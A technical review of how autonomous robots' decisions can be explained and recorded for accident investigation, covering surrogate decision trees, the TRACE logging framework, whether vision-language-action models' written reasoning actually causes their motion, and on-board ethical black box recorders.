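Operators of underwater vehicles have long had to interpret behaviour they can barely observe, because acoustic messages are slow and often fail. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues built a chat interface called MIRIAM to help them do this (*Explain Yourself*, 2018). An expert watched mission videos and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why, and the researchers turned the explanations into a decision tree. MIRIAM grew out of a tool for writing reports after a mission, according to *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018).

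When an operator asks why a vehicle is spiralling upwards, MIRIAM compares the tree with the data received so far. It may answer that the vehicle is either surfacing for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth, both with medium confidence (40 to 80%). If the operator asks again after more data arrives, it may give only the GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence. It can also explain why something is not happening, for example that the vehicle may not take GPS fixes during its current transit.

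The method works with any control software, including neural networks, because it does not examine the software's internal workings. This is also a weakness for an audit, because the reasons are an expert's reconstruction and are faithful only where the expert is right about the software.

In *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), 21 specialists in underwater vehicles watched missions with one of three styles of explanation. On average, they rated their understanding at 5.9 out of 7 when given several brief possible reasons, 5.3 when given several detailed ones, and 5.0 when given a single detailed one. With a single reason, the system could appear inconsistent when new data arrived. The study did not test whether the participants' understanding was correct. A later paper, *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), describes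 the improvement from MIRIAM's explanations as marginal.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed 238 members of the public videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its missions, and asked them for the cause before and after they read an explanation. One style of explanation gave only the history: the robot had set off, slowed to a stop and could not continue. It made participants more confident but no more accurate. Adding the cause, in this case low power, improved both. Most robot logs resemble the first style, so reading one may also make an investigator more confident but no more accurate.

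Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) replaced the human expert with machine learning. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, they trained a decision tree to imitate a marine vehicle's control software, using data on the vehicle's state and the behaviour it chose. The tree's branches then supplied the reasons. They tested this only in simulation and planned to run the explanation software ashore, where it would depend on data sent by the vehicle.

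The follow-up, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023), used 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions. The tree was about 90% accurate at predicting which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out. In a trial with two real surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, accuracy rose to 99%. The trial was probably easier, though, because it left out position-holding, one of the behaviours the tree had confused with others in simulation.

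A copy's correct prediction also does not prove that its reason is correct, since it can reach the same result in a different way. In one simulated scene, the tree gave a false explanation because a progress signal had not changed, although the vehicle had already started its survey. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the data lacked one of the control software's internal states. In the same scene, the tree had used three inputs, but a standard method for attributing results to inputs identified only one. A copy can help an operator during a mission, but an investigator would be better off with a log that includes the missing state.

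### TRACE: a full record of every decision

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes building the record into the decision software from the start. The proposed framework, TRACE, has four layers, and each one adds to a record of every decision:

1. The perception layer lists the objects detected. It links each one to the sensors and the parts of their data that support it, and gives a confidence level.
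2. The belief layer draws conclusions, such as "aisle blocked", and stores the chain of observations and probabilities behind each one.
3. The action layer stores the chosen command, the alternatives, the rationale and the conditions under which the choice would have been different.
4. The verification layer compares the intended motion with the actual motion and writes the time-stamped record.

In Temel's sample trace, a worker is 1.5 m away and the robot stops. The rationale gives the distance and a collision risk of 0.70. The trace also records that the robot would have slowed instead if the worker had been at least 2.0 m away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2.

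Temel tested TRACE in a simulated warehouse with five situations, including pedestrians at various distances and an approaching forklift. Each ran for 100 decisions. Three measures assess the record:

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Share of the factors in a decision that have a documented link to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
| Temporal continuity | Share of the time without a gap in the record | 99.0% |
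| Decision reconstructability | Share of decisions with the action, alternatives and rationale all in the log | 98.1% |

Keeping the record took 0.12 milliseconds per decision. Temel puts this at about 1% of the available time, but at ten decisions a second it is only 0.12%. The record grows by 2 to 5 kB per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 GB a day, roughly 5 to 12 times as fast as the safety supervisor's record. To save space in a large fleet, Temel would keep full detail for 24 hours and then reduce routine decisions to summaries. If a worker reported an injury two days after it happened and the system had not flagged the robot's decisions, the investigator would have only the summaries.

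The percentages are weak evidence. At ten decisions a second, the 500 decisions cover only 50 seconds of driving. Temel also chose the failure rates, setting the simulation to cut off the rationale in 2% of decisions and leave the counterfactuals unfinished in 2.5%. Those two settings alone should leave about 22 of the 500 records incomplete, and the paper reports 23. The result mostly reflects the settings, so it does not predict how often a real robot would lose data.

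The paper's figures also conflict. If 23 of 500 records were incomplete, reconstructability was 95.4%, not the reported 98.1%. The paper scores each decision as either reconstructable or not, so the 96.6% it gives for one set of 100 decisions is impossible. It reports temporal continuity of 99.0% overall, but its scores for the five situations average 99.8%.

TRACE's advantage over other methods is equally uncertain, because Temel did not run them. Temel estimated scores for LIME and SHAP, which calculate how much each input contributed to a single output of a model. Both score zero for continuity because they were not designed to keep a record over time. A fairer comparison would be with HEXAR or with an ordinary logger that stored the same fields.

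The design is still useful as a list of what to record. It can work with existing software that exposes its detected objects, beliefs and candidate actions, but a neural network that turns images directly into motion may not expose them. Temel acknowledges that real hardware could behave differently and that nobody has tested whether investigators find the records helpful.

The biggest gap is that all three measures check only whether a reason is present, not whether it is correct. The paper reports no test of correctness, but an investigator could use the counterfactuals to run one. For example, they could change the logged distance from 1.5 m to 2.0 m, rerun the decision software and see whether it slows the robot instead of stopping it.

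Even a decision that passes these checks may not have caused the motion. Suppose that in the warehouse incident the watchdog began braking at 14:03:07.80, and a tenth of a second later the planner detected the worker and also chose to stop. The TRACE record would contain the action, the alternatives, the rationale and a link to the scanner, and the verification layer would confirm that the robot was slowing down as intended. The record would score perfectly on all three measures, but an investigator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the planner had started the stop. The investigator could correct this error from the motor log if it recorded the source number of each target, because the first falling target would have the watchdog's number.

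## Written reasoning from learned robot policies

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", into robot motion. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. No single weight stands for a rule, so engineers cannot name the parts of a VLA as they can with a behaviour tree or a cost table. Some VLAs write a few sentences of reasoning before they move. An investigator has to find out whether those sentences influenced the motion before using them as a reason trace.

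### From camera images to motion

One call to a VLA usually has four steps:

1. Software resizes the camera images and converts the instruction into *tokens*, the small units that the network processes.
2. A vision encoder turns the images into tokens too.
3. A language model processes all the tokens together, often with the robot's joint positions.
4. An action generator produces a *chunk*, a short series of future actions, which the robot's controller carries out one by one.

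Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, timed 18 open models on computers small enough for a robot to carry. The models differ mainly in how they generate a chunk. Flow matching starts from random numbers and refines the whole chunk over several steps. Parallel decoding produces it in one pass, while other models write it piece by piece, like a sentence. These are some of the results on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor:

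| Model | How it generates actions | Time per call | Actions per call | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Flow matching | 0.08 s | 30 | 3 ms |
| π0.5 | Flow matching | 0.41 s | 50 | 8 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Parallel decoding | 0.25 s | 8 | 31 ms |
| π0-FAST | Piece by piece | 0.99 s | 10 | 99 ms |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written reasoning, then actions | 2.40 s | 10 | 240 ms |

The benchmark's simulated robot carries out one action every 50 ms, and only 10 of the 19 configurations generated actions that fast. A model's size explained at most 15% of the variation in speed. The number of steps it had to compute one after another affected speed much more, which is why written reasoning is so slow. DeepThinkVLA takes 2.4 seconds to plan half a second of motion, but a call took 0.14 seconds when Xu and colleagues masked the reasoning.

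Chunks also limit what can count as a reason for an action, because the model chooses every action in a chunk from the same image. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 50 lasts 2.5 seconds. If the robot carries out the whole chunk before the next call, the last action is based on an image about 2.5 seconds old. If the arm then hits a hand that moved into its path one second earlier, the model had no information about the hand, whatever its text says about the scene. The log therefore has to link each action to the image used to choose it.

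### On board or on a server

Xu and colleagues ran models with up to 8 billion weights on the Jetson. With specialised software and weights stored in as few as 4 bits each, π0.5, which has about 4 billion weights, took 44 ms to produce a chunk of ten actions. These results suggest that the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is too pessimistic about today's open models when it concludes that on-board computers can host reflexes but not a model's full capability.

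Several other models run fully on board. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a model for general-purpose manipulation that was available only to selected testers in July. The 2025 version took 250 ms to get from perception to action, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini on device*. Figure runs both parts of Helix on the humanoid. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report a small model that works entirely offline and completes about 6.6 calls a second. They measured its timing but not its success at tasks.

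Operators still have good reasons to use servers. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a powerful server could answer up to about three times faster than an on-board computer, even with the Wi-Fi delay included. It also cites earlier work in which on-board computing cut a robot's operating time by up to about 45%. But the survey reports an average cloud round trip of about 100 ms, which is too slow for control loops that must respond within tens of milliseconds.

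The choice of where to run the model determines what is left when the link fails:

| Where the model runs | What remains after link loss |
|---|---|
| Entirely on the robot | The whole model |
| A small model on the robot, a large one on a server | The small model, which fails more often |
| Task-level model in the cloud, motion network on the robot | Motion towards the last goal received, until the goal is out of date |
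| Entirely on a server | The rest of the current chunk, then a fallback |

In every case the robot should also keep its motor loops and its safety supervisor.

*VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) indicates roughly how much a robot's success rate drops when it has only its small model. In simulation, the robot ran a small VLA and called a large one on a server only when the small one seemed likely to fail. This raised success by 11 to 22 percentage points over the small model alone and came within 2 to 4 points of using the server all the time. The small model alone was therefore between 13 and 26 points worse than the server. A link failure would do the most harm during a handover, when the small model already seems likely to fail. The log also has to show which model produced each chunk.

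*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a different split of work between the cloud and the robot that makes short delays less harmful. The cloud sends a description of the task as a list of numbers, and an on-board network combines it with live camera images to choose the motion. The arm can then react to a moved object even if the cloud's message is late. According to the paper, a long disconnection can make even the task description invalid, so the robot still needs time stamps and a local fallback.

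### Consistent text and text that causes the motion

In a typical reasoning VLA, the text goes back into the network before the action generator runs. DeepThinkVLA, for instance, may describe where the stove is, note that the arm is near its knob and finish with "Turn the knob on the stove". The action generator then receives this text with the images and the instruction. The text can influence the motion, but the generator can also work from the images and the instruction alone.

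Some designs produce text separately from actions. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), a model for drones, takes 51 ms to produce an action and 150 to 165 ms to produce an answer in sentences, so its designers treat the sentences as a slower background service. The drone could carry out about three actions before one answer was finished, and that answer could not have caused any of them.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the difference between fitting an action and causing it. They divide a driving model's text into a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a chosen manoeuvre z₃. Let o be the camera images and a the path that the model plans. In a strictly faithful model, information would flow along a single chain:

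o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

The path would depend only on the manoeuvre, with probability p(a | z₃). In an ordinary reasoning VLA, the path depends on the whole text and directly on the images, with probability π(a | z, o), so the model can choose a path from the images without using its own text.

A trace is *consistent* if its parts fit together. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs: images and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and path, and justification and path. For each pair (u, v), R(u, v) is 1 if the two fit and 0 if they do not. The score for the whole trace is the product:

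F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

A single mismatch makes F zero. To show that the text *causes* the action, a researcher has to change the text. If the researcher overwrites z₃ with "turn right", written do(z₃ = turn right), the model must plan a right turn even if the images indicate that it should drive straight on.

Foutter and colleagues prove that, if the checks are perfect, every model that passes the causal test also produces consistent traces. However, a model can produce consistent traces and still fail the causal test. For example, two hypothetical warehouse robots could both write their text from the camera image, but robot A then chooses its motion from the text, while robot B chooses it from the image.

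| Camera image | Text | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker ahead | "Worker ahead, stop" | Stops | Stops |
| Empty aisle | "Aisle clear, drive on" | Drives on | Drives on |
| Worker ahead | Overwritten: "Aisle clear, drive on" | Drives on | Stops |

Normal operation produces only the first two rows, in which the robots' logs are identical and F is always 1, so recording more such cases would not distinguish the robots. Only the intervention in the last row distinguishes them. It also shows that faithfulness and safety are different properties, since only robot B stops for the worker, even though its text explains nothing about its motion.

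The strict chain is probably too demanding for a robot arm, because "grasp the cup" does not give the cup's position to the nearest millimetre. Researchers usually run a weaker test, in which they keep the images, replace the text and check whether the motion changes as the new text describes. Any other change shows only that the text has an effect. The test also needs repeated runs with the original text, because a model may choose different actions by chance. Ideally, it also includes some runs with no text.

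### When the plan and the motion part ways

A model can write a correct plan and then do something else. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA to write down all the steps of a task, the steps already finished, and the next step. The version trained on the smallest dataset wrote correct plans every time on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the motion. In one example, the model wrote that the next step was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

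To close this gap, the researchers had the model propose ten motions for each step. Software simulated each motion, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, compared the predicted final image with the written step. The robot carried out the first motion that GPT-4o judged to match. In tests with 50 simulated trials per task, this improved success on familiar tasks by 8%, to between 94 and 97%. With a changed background and camera position, success was only 45%, though still more than 17% better than the next-best method. The procedure took 347 ms.

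This design would be useful to an auditor because the rejected motions are genuine alternatives, and the robot could log each one with the reason for its rejection. The design would be harder to use on a robot without a link. The tests predicted each outcome with copies of the simulator the robot was working in, but a real robot would need its own model of its surroundings. GPT-4o also runs in a data centre, so the checks would stop when the link failed.

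Foutter and colleagues looked for the same gap in driving. They compared two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model, from before and after a training stage that rewarded accurate paths. For 200 driving samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its text was unchanged or worse. The connection between good text and good driving was weak, though some categories contained few samples.

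They then trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the five pairs. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. On 250 held-out labels, the critic reached a balanced accuracy of 87%. The researchers used its verdicts as an extra reward while training a driving model and tested the result on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

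| Training reward | Fully consistent traces | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate path only | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Accurate path and the critic's verdict | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Consistency improved greatly with only a small loss of accuracy. But Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and judged the final traces, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The tests also only compared planned paths with recorded ones, without having the car drive the planned paths.

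In a further test, the team edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. The model trained with the critic produced correct text and a correct path that agreed with each other in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with one answer per scene, the percentages correspond to about five scenes against three. The difference is more convincing for paths alone, which were correct in 31.8% of cases against 15.4%. Neither result shows that the text caused the path, because the editing changed the image, and robot B would respond to a changed image just as robot A would.

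### Changing the text and watching the robot

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) directly altered the model's written reasoning. They tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 600 episodes per condition. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the camera image does not show which task the robot should do, and the model has to get the goal from words.

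| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct, restored by the researchers | 59.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |

The important comparison is between the second and third rows, where the model received the same wrong instruction. In the third row, the researchers replaced its reasoning with the text it wrote when the instruction was correct. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). All ten tasks improved, by 10 to 87 points. Robot B would not have improved, so the text must have caused part of the motion.

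Trinh and colleagues wrote down beforehand that they expected the restored reasoning to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it remained 38 points below. The wrong instruction evidently kept much of its influence. Their method of inserting text also duplicated the markers around it, and nobody measured how that affected success. The duplicated markers contain no information about the goal, so they cannot explain the recovery, but they may have changed its size.

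Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected reasoning while the model was writing it. A second model estimated, word by word, whether the finished text would be correct. When the estimate fell too low, it steered the next words towards a better continuation. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the finished texts were correct. The team tried this on Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA:

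| | Alpamayo 1.5 (driving) | DeepThinkVLA (manipulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | From 75.9% to 90.0% | From 69.3% to 90.2% for claims about the grasp |
| Effect on behaviour | Collisions on 300 difficult clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7% | Success went from 78.9% to 78.3% in 1,509 episodes |
| Time per step, with the correction | 2.3 s on an H100 chip | 4.4 s on an A100 chip |

In driving, the planned path improved in the way the substituted text indicated. In one scene the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning cited the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers substituted text about the arrow, the planned path changed from continuing through the turn to slowing for a stop. The benefit came mostly in difficult scenes. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

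The correction changed the outcome of 145 manipulation episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. Without the correction, when DeepThinkVLA generated text about an upcoming grasp or release, the gripper moved the right way in 9% of cases, moved the wrong way in 15% and hardly moved in 76%. The wrong-way movements are stronger evidence of a mismatch between text and action than the cases with little movement, because an arm that is still approaching an object does not need to close its gripper in the next half-second.

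Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text outright in 100 episodes. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning and 91% with none. These differences could be due to chance, and the test could have missed a true effect of up to about 10 points. Removing the text changed about 19% of the gripper commands, so the actions depended on it, but changing the text's meaning did not move the arm in a corresponding direction.

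Neither corrected model is fast enough for a robot that has to react. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 32 m in 2.3 seconds. The times were also measured on data-centre chips, which a robot cannot use without a link.

### Why two studies of one model seem to disagree

Trinh and colleagues found a large benefit from correct reasoning in DeepThinkVLA, but Karnik and colleagues found almost none. The studies differ mainly in the instruction they gave the model. Trinh and colleagues gave it a wrong instruction and an image that fitted all ten tasks, so the restored text was its only source for the right goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, and a model already told to put the cream cheese in the bowl may gain little from a better sentence about whether it is holding the cream cheese.

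The measured effect of wrong reasoning also depends on the choice of tasks. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, it lowered scores by about 19 to 21 points on tasks where only language sets the goal, but by 3 to 6 points on three other groups of tasks. Karnik and colleagues measured success across all four groups, which would dilute an effect that occurs mostly in one of them.

These differences do not fully explain why the two teams' results disagree. When Trinh and colleagues left the instruction correct, wrong reasoning still lowered performance by 20.8 points. Karnik and colleagues inserted false statements into the reasoning and found no loss. If Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes came equally from the four groups, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured would predict an average loss of about 8 points. For false statements about which object was involved, Karnik and colleagues'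 interval includes losses of at most 5 points. The two teams also inserted text and chose false statements differently, and either difference could account for the remaining disagreement. Running both procedures on the same episodes would show whether the procedures are responsible.

An investigator cannot rely on a general verdict about whether a model's reasoning is faithful. The same network's actions depended on its text when the text was the only source for the goal, but depended little on the text's meaning when the network had another source. The useful test is to rerun the model with the images and instruction from the incident, first with the original text and then with the text changed.

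### Reasoning that nobody can read

Some developers have stopped using text for reasoning. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that a sentence such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many chunks and gives little guidance about the action needed now. Their model reasons in *continuous thoughts*, lists of numbers that it never decodes into words. On two real robots, it improved average subtask success by 40.4% and 26.3% over π0.5. The latents in Helix are similar to these continuous thoughts.

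The training makes it likely that these numbers influence the motion. A second copy of the model has to predict the right actions from the same numbers, and the action generator has no separate path that bypasses them. An investigator could run the intervention test by swapping one list of numbers for another. If the arm then moved differently, the investigator would know that the list affected the motion, but not what it meant. Anyone can read DeepThinkVLA's text, though it may not affect the motion. If designs that reason in numbers keep outperforming those that reason in text, written reasoning may become rarer on the robots that investigators have to examine.

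### Networks small enough to trace

Another approach is to make the network small enough for an engineer to follow its calculation. In 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues introduced *neural circuit policies* and used one to keep a car in its lane. Conventional image-processing layers reduced each camera image to 32 numbers. A network of 19 artificial neurons with 253 connections then turned these into a steering command. The researchers took the layout from the nervous system of a tiny worm, in which signals pass through successive groups of nerve cells to reach the muscles. Each artificial neuron follows an equation in which its speed of response depends on the input.

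A car could log all 19 neurons 30 times a second and use about 8 MB of storage an hour. An investigator could then work backwards from a sudden turn to the connections that contributed most to it. This account would be faithful to the calculation because it would consist of the numbers that produced the steering command.

It would still not be a reason in the ordinary sense. The 32 inputs have no names, and the image-processing layers behind them are much harder to trace than the 19 neurons. If neuron 7 turned the wheel because input 12 rose, the investigator would have to work out what input 12 responds to. The network also handles only one narrow task and takes no spoken or written instructions.

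In 2022, Hasani and colleagues published a faster version of these networks that replaces the step-by-step solution of the equations with a direct formula. In 2023, Makram Chahine and colleagues used related networks to fly drones towards a target, including in surroundings that differed from the training data. Networks of this size could suit a fallback such as steering into the next free bay, where the task is narrow and the computer has to be on board. They cannot replace a VLA that has to understand instructions such as "put the soup in the basket".

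### What to store for a learned policy

Since a VLA has no rules to log, its record has to let an investigator repeat the call and test it.

| Store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The images exactly as the network received them, the robot's state and the instruction | To rerun the call and to see what information the model lacked |
| The version of the weights and software, the number format and where the model ran | To rerun the right model in the same way |
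| The random seed | Flow matching starts from random numbers, and the seed determines which ones |
| The whole chunk, and the actions that the robot carried out | To compare with a rerun, and to find actions that a safety supervisor changed or a new chunk replaced |
| Any text, with the times at which the model started and finished writing it | To test whether the text influenced the motion |

If a robot stores everything except the outputs, a rerun may not reproduce them. Xu and colleagues compiled π0.5 twice with the same settings on the same computer, and the two versions gave opposite gripper commands for one image. With SmolVLA, even repeated calls to the same running program could differ by almost as much. But Trinh and colleagues reproduced their entire evaluation exactly, so repeatability depends on the model and the software around it. The manufacturer should measure repeatability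 before an investigator has to rely on it.

The outputs take up little space, since a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each fits in 1.4 kB. Two uncompressed 256-by-256-pixel colour images take about 390 kB, or roughly 570 MB an hour if the robot calls the model every 2.5 seconds. Any compression should be lossless, because even slightly altered pixels could change the rerun.

The robot should label the text as a claim by the model and store it in a separate field from measured values such as distance. Suppose a reasoning VLA had been running on the warehouse robot when it lost contact with its fleet manager, and the log contained the sentence "A worker has stepped out, so I am stopping." If the model received the image at 14:03:07.50 and took 2.4 seconds, as DeepThinkVLA does, it finished at 14:03:09.90. The watchdog began braking the robot at 14:03:07.80, and the robot had stopped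 by 14:03:09.80, before the model finished. The time stamps alone would prove that the sentence was wrong about the cause of the stop, even though it was right about the worker.

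## Recording on board and protecting the record without a server

While the link works, a server can receive a copy of the robot's images, motor targets and reason traces within minutes. During an outage, the robot's own recorder may hold the only copy, so it must protect the data until someone retrieves it.

### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store their sensor data and internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

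The draft defines three kinds of record. Each one includes its own size, the date and time by the recorder's clock, and a checksum.

| Record | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Name, manufacturer, contact details of a responsible person, version of the recorder | Model version, serial number, operator |
| The stored data | Number of records, position of the next one, times of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
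| Operation | Time by the robot's clock | Motor commands and positions, battery level, sensor readings, sound, camera images, decisions and their reasons, Wi-Fi status |

The draft makes nearly everything an investigator would want optional, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that stores little more than the time. The Wi-Fi field would be particularly useful after a link loss. If it shows a good connection while no orders arrive, the fault probably lies beyond the robot's radio.

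The suggested recording rates are low, at once every 2 seconds for motors and short-range sensors and once every 10 seconds or less for cameras. The warehouse robot took 2 seconds to brake to a stop, so recording every 2 seconds might have captured only one moment of the braking. These rates suit a slow companion robot better than one that moves at 2 m/s.

In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called the draft standard incomplete because it covers only the data and their format. By then his team had built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. The e-puck recorder, described in *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), stores two motor values, eight infrared readings, the battery level and a code for the current decision. A reason such as "avoid obstacle right" could accompany the code.

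The team also staged mock accidents to see whether investigators could use such records. According to RoboTIPS, the research project behind the recorder, investigators correctly worked out what part a care robot had played in one staged in 2022 and why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in another in 2023.

A third trial exposed weaknesses in the recorder. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a powered suit that sent 12 values a second over Bluetooth to a laptop. A minor fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the record, so the investigators could not be confident whether the wearer had pushed a colleague. Later the team cut the suit's power, as planned, and every value fell to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power, but a broken recorder could have produced the same zeros.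 They recommended a regular heartbeat entry to show that the robot was switched on and working.

If the data is sent over Bluetooth, the recorder can also lose its connection to the robot. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a more robust design, with a separate recorder that has its own power supply and only reads the robot's data traffic.

There is little sign that industry has adopted the draft. *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*, from the Responsible Technology Institute, reports a presentation to British policy makers and robotics experts. The RoboTIPS news, which runs to March 2025, also mentions the mock accidents and a place among the finalists for a research award. Neither source names a manufacturer that sells robots with the recorder.

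### How much fits on a disk

Suppose a humanoid robot has 30 joints and logs four signals for each: target position, measured position, speed and motor current. At 8 bytes per value and 1,000 readings a second, that makes

30 × 4 × 8 × 1,000 = 960,000 bytes a second,

or about 3.5 GB an hour. Cameras need far more. *Boxi* (2025), which describes a sensor package for research robots, reports about 25 GB for ten minutes of recording. Its cameras account for roughly 21 GB of this and its laser scanners for 3 GB.

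| What the robot stores | Data per hour | Time to fill 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| The safety supervisor's entries, 100 a second | 14 MB | 8 years |
| Signals from 30 joints | 3.5 GB | 12 days |
| Joint signals and sensors like Boxi's | 153 GB | 6.5 hours |

A robot's recorded reasons take up much less storage than its images. Even TRACE's full decision records, at up to 4.2 GB a day, would take nearly eight months to fill the disk. Cutting the images would therefore save the most space, but they may be the only evidence of whether the robot's reasons matched its surroundings.

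Compression helps to some extent. Storing each joint value in 4 bytes instead of 8 halves the total, and a 4-byte value is usually still more precise than the sensor. Taking 100 readings a second instead of 1,000 cuts the total by a factor of ten, but a knock that lasts 5 milliseconds can then fall between two readings. Video compression saves the most space but rules out an exact rerun of a learned policy.

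Most recorders limit storage use with a *ring buffer*, in which the newest data overwrites the oldest once the memory is full. The draft standard for the ethical black box prescribes one. An *event trigger* can keep part of the buffer from being overwritten. The recorder copies the previous 30 seconds and the next 30 into protected storage when the watchdog expires, the safety supervisor overrides a command, a motor current jumps or somebody presses the emergency stop. With sensors like Boxi's, each event takes about 2.6 GB, so 1 TB holds about 390 events.

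Triggers work only for events that engineers anticipated. If a worker jumps out of the way of a robot that has failed to detect them, the robot may not brake, override anything or touch anyone, so no trigger fires, although this near miss is more alarming than most emergency stops. A continuous low-rate record would preserve at least the robot's path and speed, and a button would let workers save the last minute of images.

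### When the outage outlasts the memory

Overwriting old recordings does little harm while the server receives a copy of everything, but once the link fails it can erase the only copy. Suppose the warehouse robot records 153 GB an hour on a 1 TB disk and loses its link at 14:03, just as the worker steps out. The robot brakes and waits in the aisle with its cameras running. From about 20:30, new images of the empty aisle overwrite the recording of the incident. If the link returns at 08:00 the next morning, the recording goes back only to about 01:30.

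Several simple measures would prevent this. The recorder can treat link loss as a trigger and protect the minute around it. It can record less while the robot stands still. When space runs out, it can delete routine images first and decisions last, and keep anything the server has not yet confirmed receiving. One override a minute would fill all 390 places in protected storage in six and a half hours, so the site also needs a rule for which events to keep. Keeping only the latest would lose the start of the outage, and an accident at the end would be lost if only the earliest were kept.

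Engineers also have to decide what the robot does when it can no longer store records. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents and gives no answer until it has stored its decision. If no answer comes, the agent's software either refuses the action or lets it run and leaves a *gap marker*, a stored note that the action ran without a recorded decision. A robot could refuse new orders when it cannot record the decision, but it must never refuse a safety stop for that reason, because it could hit someone. It should stop first, then leave a gap marker as soon as it can write again.

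### Crashes and power cuts

A computer normally holds new data in memory and writes it to disk a little later, so a power cut in between erases it. Forcing each record to disk immediately prevents this loss but is slower. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured both methods on one Apple computer, which handled about 27,000 signed records a second when it left them in memory and about 242 when it forced each one to disk.

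A planner that makes ten decisions a second can therefore force each decision to disk. A motor loop that produces 1,000 readings a second is too fast for this, but it could write them in batches of 100 and lose at most about a tenth of a second of data. An impact that breaks the battery cable may cut power before the last batch is written, so the recorder also needs enough stored energy to finish writing.

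A power cut can also leave the last record half written. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it removes an incomplete final record so that an ordinary power cut isn't mistaken for tampering, but it rejects the log if any complete record is damaged.

Loggers can also lose entries without a crash. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested several computer loggers under heavy load. Existing loggers lost 31 to 98% of their entries, while the team's own design, Nitro, lost almost none. A robot's logger is likely to be busiest during an incident, when many components report errors at once. Numbering the entries at the source at least shows how many are missing.

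### The people in the recording

A robot that records enough to explain an accident also records the people who walk past it. The draft standard has fields for camera images and sound, which could include private conversations. A manager could use the footage to check how long workers' breaks last. But an injured worker may need it to prove that the robot was at fault, so a ban on recording images would not always protect the people in them.

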